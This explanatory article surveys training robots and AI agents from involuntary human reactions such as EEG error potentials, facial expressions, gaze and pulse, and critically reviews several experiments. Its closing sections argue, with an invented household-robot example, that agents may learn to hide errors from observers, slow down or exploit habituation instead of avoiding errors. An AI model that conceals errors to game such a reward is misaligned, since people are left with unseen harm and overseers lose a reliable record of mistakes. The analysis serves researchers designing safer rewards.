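# Training agents on involuntary human reactions: avoiding alarm without avoiding error

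## Involuntary reactions and how they become a reward

Learning from involuntary human reactions is a form of machine learning in which a robot or program adjusts its behavior to bodily responses that people do not choose to give. Candidate signals include the brain's electrical responses to errors, gaze, pupil size, facial expression, pulse, and sweating of the skin. For example, if a robot arm swings close to a bottle and alarms the person watching, a sensor and software turn the reaction into a lower score, which makes the arm less likely to repeat the movement. A system can therefore improve its score by making fewer errors, which is what its designers want, or by making errors that alarm people less.

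Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, a kind of learning by trial and error. An agent (for example, the program that controls a robot) observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy so as to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write the return from time t as

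G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 0 only the next reward matters; with γ near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

The agent gets better at whatever the reward measures. The simplest choice is a sparse reward, which the agent receives only when it completes the task. An untrained agent may almost never do that, and then it has nothing to learn from. A detailed reward for progress along the way takes expert tuning and may contain loopholes. Poole and Lee give the example of a cleaning robot that dirties a room again to get more reward for cleaning it.

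### Explicit and implicit feedback

Designers can also let people judge the agent. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) define explicit feedback as feedback that an observer gives consciously and that a system can use directly, such as a button press or a choice between two video clips. Implicit feedback is information that people convey indirectly, for instance through facial expressions. Poole and Lee use "implicit" only for visible social cues and call biological signals such as brain activity and heart rate "intrinsic" feedback, while many other researchers call both implicit. The broader usage is more convenient because in every case the system uses a reaction that the person did not intend as instruction.

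Whether a reaction meets that condition depends partly on what the experimenters tell participants. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) points out that some supposedly implicit experiments ask people to teach the agent through their reactions, which makes the feedback partly explicit. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took more care in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Their participants watched a simulated taxi that won or lost real money for them, and knew only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

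The main attraction of implicit feedback is that it requires no effort from the observer. Cui and colleagues observe that people already scowl at robot vacuum cleaners, and a system that could interpret the scowl would not need to ask them for ratings. Reactions can also convey preferences that people would struggle to express as a formula, such as how much room a robot arm should leave around a glass. However, Cui and colleagues expect reactions to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching and to be harder to interpret.

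Speed is another motive. Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, note that a brain response arrives without the delay of pressing a button, so a system can more easily tie it to the action that caused it. However, Poole and Lee describe the research as inconclusive on whether biological feedback comes faster and more consistently than explicit feedback.

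Some users can give very little feedback other than implicit feedback. Research on brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain activity into commands, has long concentrated on people with paralysis, including those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014), a review of the field, describes a spelling program that used the brain's error response to correct wrongly chosen letters. The program improved the performance of six people with motor disabilities, five of whom had ALS, and the ALS patients' error responses resembled those of healthy people.

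### Error-related potentials

An error-related potential (ErrP) is a change in scalp voltage shortly after a person perceives an error. Researchers record it by electroencephalography (EEG), usually with electrodes in a cap. When people make a mistake themselves, the response has an early negative part and a later positive part. *Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2015) places the negative part about 50 to 100 milliseconds after the error and the positive part at about 200 to 400 milliseconds. *Single‐Trial Relationships Between the Error‐Related Negativity, Pe, Error‐Related Pupillary Dilation Response* (LoTemplio, Silcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers think the negative part reflects mere detection of the error and the positive part conscious awareness of it.

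People respond less strongly and later to errors they watch, such as a robot's, than to their own. Wang and colleagues place the negative peak at 200 to 350 milliseconds and the positive one at 250 to 500. *Beyond passive observation* reports a wider range for the negative part, from 50 to 350 milliseconds, and puts the positive part near 600. The effect can be faint. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people watched the answers of a supposed partner in another room. Over the middle of the scalp, the negative peak averaged 2.63 microvolts after the partner's errors and 2.07 after correct answers. This difference appeared only when the partner was wrong half the time and vanished when the partner was wrong 80 percent of the time. The later positive wave was larger for correct answers.

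The shape of the response also varies between experiments. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) compared studies of people watching a machine err. With a moving cursor, the difference between error and correct trials showed a positive peak at 200 milliseconds, a negative peak at 260 and a second positive peak at 330. With a robot, it showed only a positive peak at 300 milliseconds and a negative peak at 400. The reviewers could not identify a standard waveform for any type of ErrP, so a designer has to fit the detector to data rather than look for a known shape.

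An ErrP can reflect surprise as well as error. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite growing evidence that the response arises when an outcome differs from what the person expected, and rare events strengthen it. Rarity doesn't fully explain ErrPs, since they still appear, though weaker, when 40 or 50 percent of outcomes are errors. Still, a detector may classify a correct but unexpected movement as a mistake.

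Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes ErrPs as "automatically and involuntarily generated". This is true in that people need no training or deliberate effort to produce them. But the response is larger when people pay more attention, and Chavarriaga and colleagues report that it tends to be smaller when people monitor a device than when they control it. An observer may be unable to suppress an ErrP at will but can still weaken it by losing interest.

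### Pupil size and gaze

The pupil widens with arousal (bodily alertness) and mental effort, and it narrows in bright light or when the eyes focus on something close, according to Mathôt's *Pupillometry* (2018). The narrowing in response to light starts after about a fifth of a second. Widening from mental effort is slower, typically peaking one to two seconds after the stimulus, according to *Binaural Fusion and Listening Effort in Children Who Use Bilateral Cochlear Implants*. Pupils also widen more after a person's own mistakes than after correct responses. LoTemplio and colleagues cite an experiment in which this effect was larger in an easier task, where people expected fewer mistakes. These findings about people's own mistakes do not show that a robot's errors widen an onlooker's pupils as much.

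Pupil size appeals to designers because a camera can measure it without touching the person, an advantage that *A Review on Human Comfort Factors, Measurements, and Improvements in Human–Robot Collaboration* stresses. It also seems to track mental effort more consistently than other eye measures do, according to *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics*. Its great weakness is that it does not distinguish good reactions from bad ones. *Pupillary and Microsaccadic Responses to Cognitive Effort and Emotional Arousal* describes research in which pupils widened more for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, and *Beyond Self-Report* also concludes that the response does not appear to depend on whether the emotion is pleasant. A pupil may widen because the robot is about to drop a cup, because it has just done something impressive, or because someone dimmed the lights.

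Gaze direction can help to establish which event a person is reacting to. It is an imperfect guide to attention, since people can attend to something at the edge of their vision without moving their eyes. Mathôt describes both eye movements and pupil responses as partly reflexive and partly voluntary. Gaze is more voluntary in the ordinary sense, because people look where they want to, but even the pupil's reflex to light is stronger when a person chooses to attend to the light.

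### Facial expression and head movement

People's facial reactions to events that matter to them don't come at a fixed delay. Cui and colleagues marked seven gestures in their recordings of people watching the simulated taxi: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Frowns tended to go with bad events and nods with good ones, and the event most often came about 1.5 seconds before the gesture began. Across all gestures, reactions were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Some reactions come early because people can see an event such as a crash coming. Because the timing varies, a system that detects a wince has to work out which of several actions caused it.

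Smiles were a poor signal of good events. They were among the most common gestures but did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events. People may smile from satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, yet several earlier systems had counted every smile as praise. Facial reactions also revealed little about how bad an event was. The taxi lost one dollar for hitting a roadblock and five for hitting a parked car, but the timing of gestures was similar around both events. Before anyone marked the gestures, six of the researchers had watched the participants' faces and tried to rank the events from good to bad without knowing what each event meant. Five did better than chance on average, but only one by a statistically significant margin.

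Facial expression is the least involuntary of these signals. Cui and colleagues cite research that treats facial displays as tools for influencing other people. On that view, a frown at a robot would be partly a message, even when nobody asked for one. People who know that a system adapts to their faces may also put on expressions to steer it. Micro-expressions, small muscle movements that last less than half a second, are spontaneous, so people cannot control them in this way. However, computer vision systems trained on acted or exaggerated faces have difficulty detecting them.

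### Skin conductance

Threat, surprise, excitement and exertion all activate the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. This causes sweating, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. Electrodes on the fingers or palm detect the rise in conductance, called a skin conductance response. *Arousal Effects on Pupil Size, Heart Rate, and Skin Conductance* (Wang, Baird and colleagues, 2018) describes skin conductance as a common measure of sympathetic activity. The response usually begins one to three seconds after its trigger and takes several more seconds to fade, so responses to events in quick succession overlap.

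Skin conductance measures the strength of arousal but does not identify its cause, since fear and delight both raise it. It is the hardest of the four signals to control directly, because people cannot sweat at will the way they can move their eyebrows. They can still raise it indirectly by taking a deep breath or thinking of something upsetting.

When a person is anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse wave in the fingertip shrinks. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, recorded this in people steering a simulated car through a maze. In one stretch of their data, the wave begins to shrink before the driver hits a wall. Such signals are appealing as rewards partly because they may warn of an accident or register a dangerous moment that ends without one.

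### From event to reward

All these signals reach the agent by the same route:

event → what the observer sees → appraisal → bodily response → decoder → reward

In Kim's simulation, a robot arm has to carry a red can past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. Suppose the event is the arm passing within a centimeter of the bottle. An observer who is looking at the can, or whose view the arm blocks, may not see it. One who does see it then appraises it by comparing it with what they expected and what they care about. A near miss will trouble someone who believes the bottle is glass more than someone who knows it is plastic. Cui and colleagues tried to control this step by tying participants' pay to the taxi's earnings, so that observers lost money when the agent did. The appraisal triggers the bodily response, whose delays and ambiguities depend on which signal the designers have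 chosen.

The decoder is a model trained on labeled examples to estimate the observer's reaction from the raw measurement. Akinola and colleagues had people watch a simulated robot move at random, one action every 1.5 seconds so that the brain responses would not overlap. A shortest-path algorithm labeled each action as correct or incorrect. From about 600 actions, a neural network learned to classify the 0.8 seconds of EEG that followed each one, with an accuracy of 55 to 75 percent depending on the person. The labels recorded whether the robot had erred, not whether the observer had noticed. If an observer missed an error, the network was still trained to classify the resulting brain activity as an error response, so some of its inaccuracy may have come from errors the observers missed.

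The last step turns the decoder's output into a number. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use

r_hf = 0.5 − p

where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the observer perceived an error. If the decoder is 90 percent sure of an error, the agent receives −0.4; if it puts the probability at 10 percent, the agent receives +0.4. A decoder with no idea either way gives 0.5, which adds nothing. Kim's thesis uses 1 − p instead. That formula ranks actions in the same order, but it never goes below zero, so the agent collects something at every step unless the decoder is certain of an error.

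Neither formula contains the distance between the arm and the bottle. The event affects the reward only through the steps between them, so a change at any step changes the reward even if the event stays the same.

### With and without a person present

In a live channel, a person reacts to the agent while it is still learning. Akinola and colleagues used one for part of their robot's training. An observer watched the robot attempt the task, and the decoder labeled each action as it happened. Live channels take a lot of human time. That experiment was limited to 1,000 labels, whereas reinforcement learning often takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

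A learned reaction model removes the need to measure a person's reactions during the agent's training. The designers record people's reactions once, then fit a model that predicts the reaction from the situation alone. McDuff and Kapoor recorded four drivers for about 20 minutes each and trained a neural network to predict pulse amplitude from the view through the windshield. During reinforcement learning, the network's prediction for each new frame supplied the reward in place of a driver's measured pulse.

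Such a model differs from a decoder, which takes a bodily signal as input and so needs a person to produce it. The system that Cui and colleagues built is a decoder. It takes only the observer's face as input and nothing about the task, which is why they could try it on a different task, but someone still has to watch. A learned reaction model takes the task as input and needs no observer, but it is limited to the situations in its training data unless someone collects more. Some experiments fall between the two. Kim and colleagues gave their decoder real EEG, but it came from a public dataset of twelve people who had watched another robot, so no one had reacted to the simulated arm that was learning.

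### Reactions as the whole reward or part of it

Designers can make the reaction the agent's only reward or add it to a reward for the task itself. McDuff and Kapoor cover both cases with one formula,

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

in which r is the task reward, such as the speed of the car, and r̃ is the predicted pulse amplitude, which is high when the driver is calm. At λ = 1 the agent cares only about the task, and at λ = 0 only about calm. Kim and colleagues instead keep the task reward whole and add a weighted reaction to it:

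r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

The task reward r_env is positive for success and negative for collisions. With α at 0.3, one of the values tested, the agent's reward drops by 0.12 when the decoder assigns a 90 percent probability to an error.

The choice determines what happens when the observer is wrong. If the reaction is the only reward, an error that nobody notices doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If the reward also includes a collision penalty, hitting the bottle reduces it whether or not anyone saw, but the penalty covers only the errors that the designers thought of and could measure. For anything else, such as how close is too close, the agent still depends on the observer.

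Akinola and colleagues use the reaction to guide exploration rather than as a reward. They train one policy to choose actions that the observer's brain would register as correct, and this policy steers the robot toward the goal early in training. A second policy learns from the sparse task reward alone. The share of attempts that the first policy controls falls steadily to zero, so by the end of training only the task reward shapes what the robot does.

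## What agents have learned from brain, face, gaze and pulse signals

Researchers have used people's brain responses, facial expressions and pulse to train game-playing programs, robot arms and a simulated car, and their gaze to train models that score chatbot answers. With these signals, agents usually learned faster, or the scoring models agreed more often with people's stated preferences. The groups of participants were small, often a dozen people or fewer, and most of the robots existed only in simulation.

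Readers can better tell whether an agent made fewer errors or just less alarming ones if they know what the observer could see, whether anyone was reacting while the agent learned, and whether the researchers counted errors separately. An agent cannot hide an error from someone who sees everything, and it cannot change reactions that were recorded beforehand. Without a separate count of errors, a drop in alarm does not show whether the agent made fewer of them.

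### Brain signals

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, used brain signals to decide when an image generator should try again. They want to help people who cannot easily speak or type, although their ten participants were healthy and had an average age of 21.5. To build a decoder, they showed each participant 130 images with the text prompts used to generate them, and asked whether each image was satisfactory. They asked again immediately afterwards and discarded inconsistent answers. The best decoder was a network pretrained on a large collection of EEG recordings. It predicted the answer with about 81 percent accuracy from two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the participant pressed a button.

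When the system is running, a person looks at an image while the decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied with it. If that probability is at least 50 percent, the system keeps the image. Otherwise a second model examines the image, rewrites the prompt and has the generator try again, up to a fixed number of attempts. No model's parameters change, so nothing carries over to the next request. For all seven generators tested, participants were satisfied with a larger share of the final images than of the first ones. The share rose from 65 to 92 percent for GPT-4o's image generator and from 3 to 28 percent for Stable Diffusion XL, the weakest of the seven.

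Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones. They did not test how much the images would have improved if the second model had rewritten the prompts equally often without any brain signal. That model never receives the EEG, only an instruction to try again, so the brain signal only determines when to stop. The loop stops at an image that seems to satisfy the viewer, which may not be correct. One test prompt asked for seven ice cubes and three coins, and an image with eight cubes could pass if the viewer didn't count them. An automated measure of how well the image matched the prompt is a partly independent check, and it also improved, from 55 to 63 for GPT-4o.

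Two experiments at Korea University in 2025 used brain responses to train simulated robot arms. In the later one, Kim and colleagues varied the weight of the decoded ErrPs in an arm's reward. The arm had to carry an object past obstacles and trained for 250,000 steps at each weight.

| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate (average ± spread) | Collisions (average ± spread) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
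| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

Giving the brain signal a moderate weight seems to have helped the arm succeed, but every spread is larger than its average. The evidence on safety is weaker still. Kim and colleagues conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but the average number of collisions was higher at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 than without the brain signal, and only slightly lower at 0.3.

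At a weight of 0.5 the arm had the fewest collisions and the fewest successes. Kim and colleagues suggest that such a strong signal makes the arm too cautious. That is plausible, but an arm that makes little progress also has fewer chances to hit something. They did not report its speed or its distance from the obstacles, either of which would help show whether it moved more cautiously. The drop in collisions is also uncertain. A count cannot fall below zero, so a spread eight times the average means that a few attempts with very many collisions account for most of the total.

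*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes the other experiment, the one with the red can that Kim also presents in a thesis. The experiment compared three rewards. With a sparse reward for success and a penalty for collisions, the arm's success rate in the last third of training was zero. Adding decoded ErrPs raised it to 0.39, and adding a hand-designed reward for staying near the ideal path raised it to 0.54. Here the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. The two experiments used different formulas and tasks, so their weights are not directly comparable and give a designer little guidance on what weight to choose.

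The arm that learned from ErrPs took less direct routes than the arm with the hand-designed reward. The ideal path was 59 percent as long as its actual path, compared with 74 percent for the arm with the hand-designed reward. Kim and colleagues expected this, because people prefer a robot to leave some room around obstacles. But the figure was 60 percent for the arm that received no brain signal, so the ErrPs do not seem to have caused the detours.

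A more basic problem with both experiments is that nobody watched either arm. The researchers replayed EEG from people who had watched another robot. A replayed response is useful for training the arm only if it suits what the arm has just done, for example an error response after a bad movement. To choose such a response, the system would need some other way of recognizing bad movements. If it played the recordings in order, the reward had nothing to do with the arm's behavior. Neither paper explains how the system matched recordings to movements. At best, the experiments show that an arm can learn from an error signal about as noisy as decoded EEG. The researchers measured success and collisions independently of the brain signal, but they could not show how an arm's behavior affects an observer.

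Earlier experiments used reactions to the task that the agent was learning. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), five people watched a program play three simple games on a grid: moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg, and finding a way through a maze. The program made one move every 1.5 seconds, and the observers could see the whole board.

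A decoder trained on the egg game also worked on the maze. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.89 for a decoder trained on the maze itself. This makes the method more practical, because a designer can reuse a decoder from an easier game instead of labeling examples from the new task. Labeling requires knowing which moves are right, and a designer who knew that would have less need of an observer.

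In the main experiment, the observers reacted to 20 sample games before the agent started learning. From the decoded reactions, Xu and colleagues fitted a model that scored the agent's moves, and they added its scores to the reward for winning. The weight of the scores after e games was

β(e) = 3e^(−e/80)

where the e in the base of the power is the mathematical constant 2.718. The weight starts at 3, falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and to 0.15 after 240. The reactions therefore guide the agent early on, while in the end it depends almost entirely on winning. It learned about 2.25 times as fast as an agent without the reactions.

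Xu and colleagues also tried a version that used a reaction to every move the agent made in training. It needed roughly 1,900 to 2,300 reactions per person, about four times as many as the main method. They describe these reactions as collected while the agent learned, but a session lasted less than 15 minutes, enough time for about 600 moves, so this version probably reused recorded reactions as well.

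In their analysis of the maze, the decoder recognized 77 percent of wrong moves into a new square but only 72 percent of errors in which the program stayed where it was. Of the ten errors it recognized most reliably, nine were moves into a new square. An agent whose only aim was to avoid ErrPs would therefore be penalized slightly less for wrongly staying put than for moving the wrong way. Staying put could not help the agent in the maze, because it still had to reach the target to win.

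In a separate test, online workers judged the maze program's moves by pressing keys. At one move every 1.5 seconds, they marked 53 percent of the wrong moves, even after Xu and colleagues had removed everyone who responded to fewer than half of the moves. The EEG decoder caught 73 percent at that pace. At one move every half second, the workers marked only 22 percent. The comparison involves different people in different conditions, but it suggests that a brain signal can keep up with moves that come too fast for deliberate feedback.

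In 2017, seven people in Bremen taught a simulated robot arm the meaning of three hand gestures. The arm's only reward came from their ErrPs. After each gesture, the arm moved left, right or forward, and it received 1 point if the decoder found no ErrP and 0 if it found one. The decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct movements, was 91 percent. The arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first. In a test with a real arm and seven participants, two of whom had also taken part in the simulation, balanced accuracy was 90 percent.

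Here people reacted to the arm as it learned, and the researchers could check every movement against the gesture or instruction that had prompted it. When the decoder missed an error, the arm received the same point as for a correct movement and became more likely to repeat the mistake. In the test with the real arm, the participants whose ErrPs the decoder missed most often had the least accurate robots at the end.

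### Facial expressions

The most thorough experiment with faces is the 2020 EMPATHIC study by Cui and colleagues. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, first drove the taxi in the simulated game themselves, so they knew which events were good or bad. Each then watched three rounds. They started with $12 each in poker chips and paid $4 a round to lease a taxi, which earned $6 for every passenger it picked up and lost money when it crashed. The researchers added or took away chips after every round.

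The taxi was not learning yet. It switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so viewers saw both good and bad events and were occasionally surprised. Software measured the viewers' facial muscle activity and head movement in each frame of video. A neural network learned to estimate from a short stretch of these measurements whether the taxi had just picked up a passenger, hit a roadblock or hit a parked car. Cui and colleagues call this network a reaction mapping.

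They then tested whether the mapping could work out from faces alone which objects were good and which were bad. Three objects and three payoffs can be paired in six ways. The system starts by treating all six as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each event:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

Here m is one of the six pairings, q is the event and x is the viewer's reaction. The left side is the pairing's new probability, and the right side is its old probability multiplied by how well it fits the network's output for that reaction. If viewers keep frowning when the taxi reaches a certain kind of object, the pairings that penalize reaching that object become more likely. On rounds the network had not trained on, the most likely pairing was closer to the truth than a random guess would be (p = 0.0024). A version trained without the researchers' hand-marked gestures did worse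 but still beat chance (p = 0.021).

For the live test, ten new people watched a taxi that learned as it drove. The taxi used their reactions to update the six probabilities and acted on whichever pairing was most likely. It did better than random driving in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favoring a pairing that leads to the best driving. Because the test took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers recruited friends and ran it in people's homes. These viewers had no money at stake and had not practiced the game, which Cui and colleagues think made the results worse.

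Cui and colleagues used the game's true score only to evaluate the live taxi's driving and never gave it to the taxi. This would have let them detect whether viewers' reactions had led the taxi to chase the wrong objects. However, the viewers saw the entire map, so the experiment could not test what happens when viewers can't see some of the errors.

Fourteen of the original participants also watched a real robot arm sort objects from a table. They earned $2 when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. Cui and colleagues adapted the mapping to give each movement a single score for how positive the viewers looked, without training it on the new task. The resulting ranking of eight movements agreed fairly well with the true payoffs (a correlation of 0.70). The top three movements all involved cans, but another can movement ranked sixth. The arm followed prerecorded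 movements and did not learn, so the experiment tested only whether the mapping could interpret faces in a new setting.

Other early systems were built to seek smiles. Cui and colleagues describe one by Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor that predicted when people would smile during a task and steered an agent toward those situations. McDuff and Kapoor cite a 2018 experiment by Jaques and colleagues, who trained a sketching program on smiles and found that its drawings then produced more positive expressions. Facial reactions were both the training signal and the measure of success. This may be fine for a sketch, which is meant to please the viewer, but the same design in a robot would leave no record of errors the viewer missed.

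### Gaze

The recent work on gaze aims to improve reward models for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers can then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This work treats gaze as a sign of attention and interest rather than alarm.

The newest of these reward models, from November 2026, uses software in place of live readers. The software predicts how long a reader would look at each word of an answer, and the reward model receives these times along with the text. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method from *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024). *Seeing Eye to AI* reports that the method improved the reward model's accuracy by more than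 10 percent.

Lee and colleagues changed how the model represents reading time. People reading English take in about three or four letters to the left of the point they are looking at and 14 or 15 to the right. The new method therefore spreads the predicted time for each word over its neighbors. The share that passes from position j to position i is proportional to

exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²)

which shrinks as the distance between the two positions grows. The model learns separate values of σ, the width of the spread, for the left and right sides. In most versions the right side came out wider, as it is in human readers. With one version of the Llama 3 language model, accuracy rose from 68 to 75 percent when the predicted reading times came before the text as a separate sequence. When the researchers added them directly to the representation of each word, it rose only from 70 to 72 percent.

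Both methods calculate gaze from the text, so they cannot show whether a real reader noticed an error. They may help a reward model weigh words more as a person would. The researchers measured how well the reward model agreed with preferences people had already stated, but did not count the factual errors in the answers it favored.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (June 2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues studied 59 online workers as they asked chatbots about topics of their choice. A webcam tracked the workers' gaze while the website recorded their mouse movements, about ten times a second. In just over half of the 1,336 tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side and said which they preferred. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict those choices from features such as how long a person spent on each answer and how far they read.

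A reward model that saw only the text was right 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding gaze and mouse movements raised this to 64 percent. Most of the gain was possible without gaze, since the model reached 63 percent with the mouse data alone. It reached 61 percent with the gaze data alone. The 64 percent may be too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features from the whole dataset, including the choices they later used to test the model. When they used all the features, accuracy was 61 percent.

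They next used the predicted choices to train eight small language models. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training. The average score rose by 0.12 with the text-only reward model. It rose by 0.35 with the reward model that used mouse data but not gaze, and this near tripling is the headline result. Adding gaze to the mouse data reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy.

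The readers in this study could easily miss errors. They had to scroll through long answers, which some barely read, and the website offered topics they had probably heard of but did not know well. According to the reward model, people tended to prefer the answer they had read further into. How far someone reads is a reasonable sign of interest but a poor test of accuracy. Nobody watched the language models during training, and the main test gave each answer one overall score instead of counting its mistakes. An answer that held people's attention could therefore earn a high reward despite errors they never reached or could not recognize.

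### Pulse

In 2018, McDuff and Kapoor used predicted pulse to train a simulated car to drive through a maze of walls and ramps. Its three separate tasks were to keep its speed up, get far from the start, and reach a goal. In each, a crash ended the attempt and subtracted 10 points. On all three tasks, the car learned faster from a suitable mixture of task reward and predicted pulse than from either alone. McDuff and Kapoor also report fewer collisions during learning.

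On footage it had not seen, the network's predictions were rough but considerably better than random ones. Its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the driver. It predicted the strongest stress responses when the car was close to a wall or turning in a tight space. This early warning of danger probably explains why the agent learned faster.

The simulator recorded every crash, so the researchers could check the car's errors without relying on the predicted pulse. But nobody reacted to the car as it learned. The network was trained on the pulses of four people who were steering for themselves, and passengers might respond differently to a car they do not control. The network also received only the view from the car's camera, so a danger outside the frame could not affect its prediction.

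Even a car trained only on the reward for calm driving had some incentive to avoid crashing. Setting the weight of the task reward to zero removed the 10-point penalty for a crash, but a crash still ended the attempt, so the car could earn no more reward for calm driving. In a task that continued after an accident, a reward based only on predicted calm would lack this safeguard.

### Room for hiding, slowing and habituation

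None of these experiments tested whether an agent would hide its errors, slow down to avoid a reaction or make people less responsive. The closest result is the simulated arm, which had few collisions but also few successes at a weight of 0.5. Most of the other agents had no way to do any of these things.

An agent can hide an error only if the observer does not see everything. Observers saw every move in the grid games and the taxi, and the people in Bremen had a clear view of the arm. The chatbot readers missed parts of what they were judging, but if a language model had learned to put its mistakes where people seldom read, the overall scores that Chang and colleagues collected would not have revealed it.

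An agent can act more gradually only if it has some control over its speed or the size of its steps. The program that Xu and colleagues trained moved one square at a time on a fixed schedule. The arm in Bremen chose between three preprogrammed movements, and the simulated car chose only its steering angle, so it could not decide to brake. The two arms at Korea University could move freely and might have learned to move slowly past the obstacles. But their EEG signals were replayed from recordings, so moving slowly would have improved the reward only if the system considered speed when choosing which recording to play.

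People have to keep reacting to an agent's errors for some time before they habituate to them. Recorded reactions stay the same however often the agent repeats an error, and each live session with the taxi lasted only one round. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping does not account for changes in what viewers expect of the taxi. Someone who has come to expect crashes may frown less at the next one, and the mapping could then rate that crash as less serious than it is.

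## Why avoiding alarm differs from avoiding error

The reason to expect that agents may learn to avoid alarm instead of error is an argument with five premises:

1. The agent's reward falls as the measured reaction rises.
2. The reaction depends on the error, but also on what the observer perceives, how suddenly it appears and how responsive the observer is.
3. The agent's actions can change at least one of those three things.
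4. Changing it sometimes costs the agent less than avoiding the error.
5. Training tends to find whatever earns the most reward for the least cost.

An agent for which all five are true can learn to make errors that alarm nobody.

### An invented example

Suppose a household robot is clearing a table while its owner watches, and the quickest route would knock and crack a glass. The numbers are invented. The crack does 10 points of harm, and if the owner sees it happen, their alarm takes 12 points off the robot's reward. The robot can go slowly around the glass, which loses 4 points for the extra time. It can also take the quick route with its arm between the glass and the owner, which loses 1 point for the extra movement and leaves a 10 percent chance that the owner is alarmed.

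| What the robot does | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks the glass in full view | −12 | −10 |
| Goes around the glass | −4 | −4 |
| Cracks the glass behind its arm | −2.2 | −11 |

The last reward is −1 − 0.1 × 12 = −2.2, and the last true value is −1 − 10 = −11. The true values include the harm and the robot's own costs but leave out the owner's distress.

Training on the reward favors hiding the crack, which is the worst of the three options. The robot does the same harm as when it makes the crack openly, and it also spends effort hiding it. Alarms fall from every time to one time in ten, so someone who had only the record of alarms might conclude that the robot had become more careful.

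The same comparison works with any numbers. Let H be the harm, A the alarm penalty and p the chance of alarm after a hidden error. Let c_avoid and c_hide be the costs of avoiding the error and of hiding it. Hiding earns more reward than avoiding when c_hide + pA < c_avoid, and it is truly worse when c_avoid < c_hide + H. Both are true when

pA < c_avoid − c_hide < H

The middle term is what the agent saves by hiding the error. Training goes wrong when that saving exceeds the expected alarm penalty but is less than the harm. In the example, the saving is 3, between 1.2 and 10. If hiding the error left more than a 25 percent chance of alarm, the expected penalty would exceed 3 and the robot would do better to go around the glass.

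A designer might therefore try a heavier penalty. With p at 10 percent, any A above 30 is enough to make the robot go around. However, decoders also report errors that did not happen. If the careful route sets off a false alarm with probability f, hiding earns more reward when

(p − f)A < c_avoid − c_hide

An error that the owner doesn't notice should set off the decoder about as often as a correct movement does, so p is close to f and the left side is close to zero. No penalty is large enough in that case, because a heavier penalty lowers the scores for hiding and for careful work by the same amount.

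### Objections to the premises

Some systems use human reactions without rewarding the agent for them. The taxi that Cui and colleagues tested used viewers' faces only as evidence of which objects to reach, so hiding a crash would not have increased its reward. A crash that viewers missed could still have led to a wrong estimate of what to avoid. Other researchers phased the reactions out during training. The argument applies mainly to designs that keep the reaction in the reward, such as the car trained on predicted pulse and the simulated arms at Korea University.

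Even in those designs, a task reward can penalize errors that nobody sees. If it subtracted 2 points for every hard knock detected by a force sensor in the robot's gripper, hiding the crack would score −4.2 and going around the glass would score −4. But this helps only with errors the designers thought to penalize.

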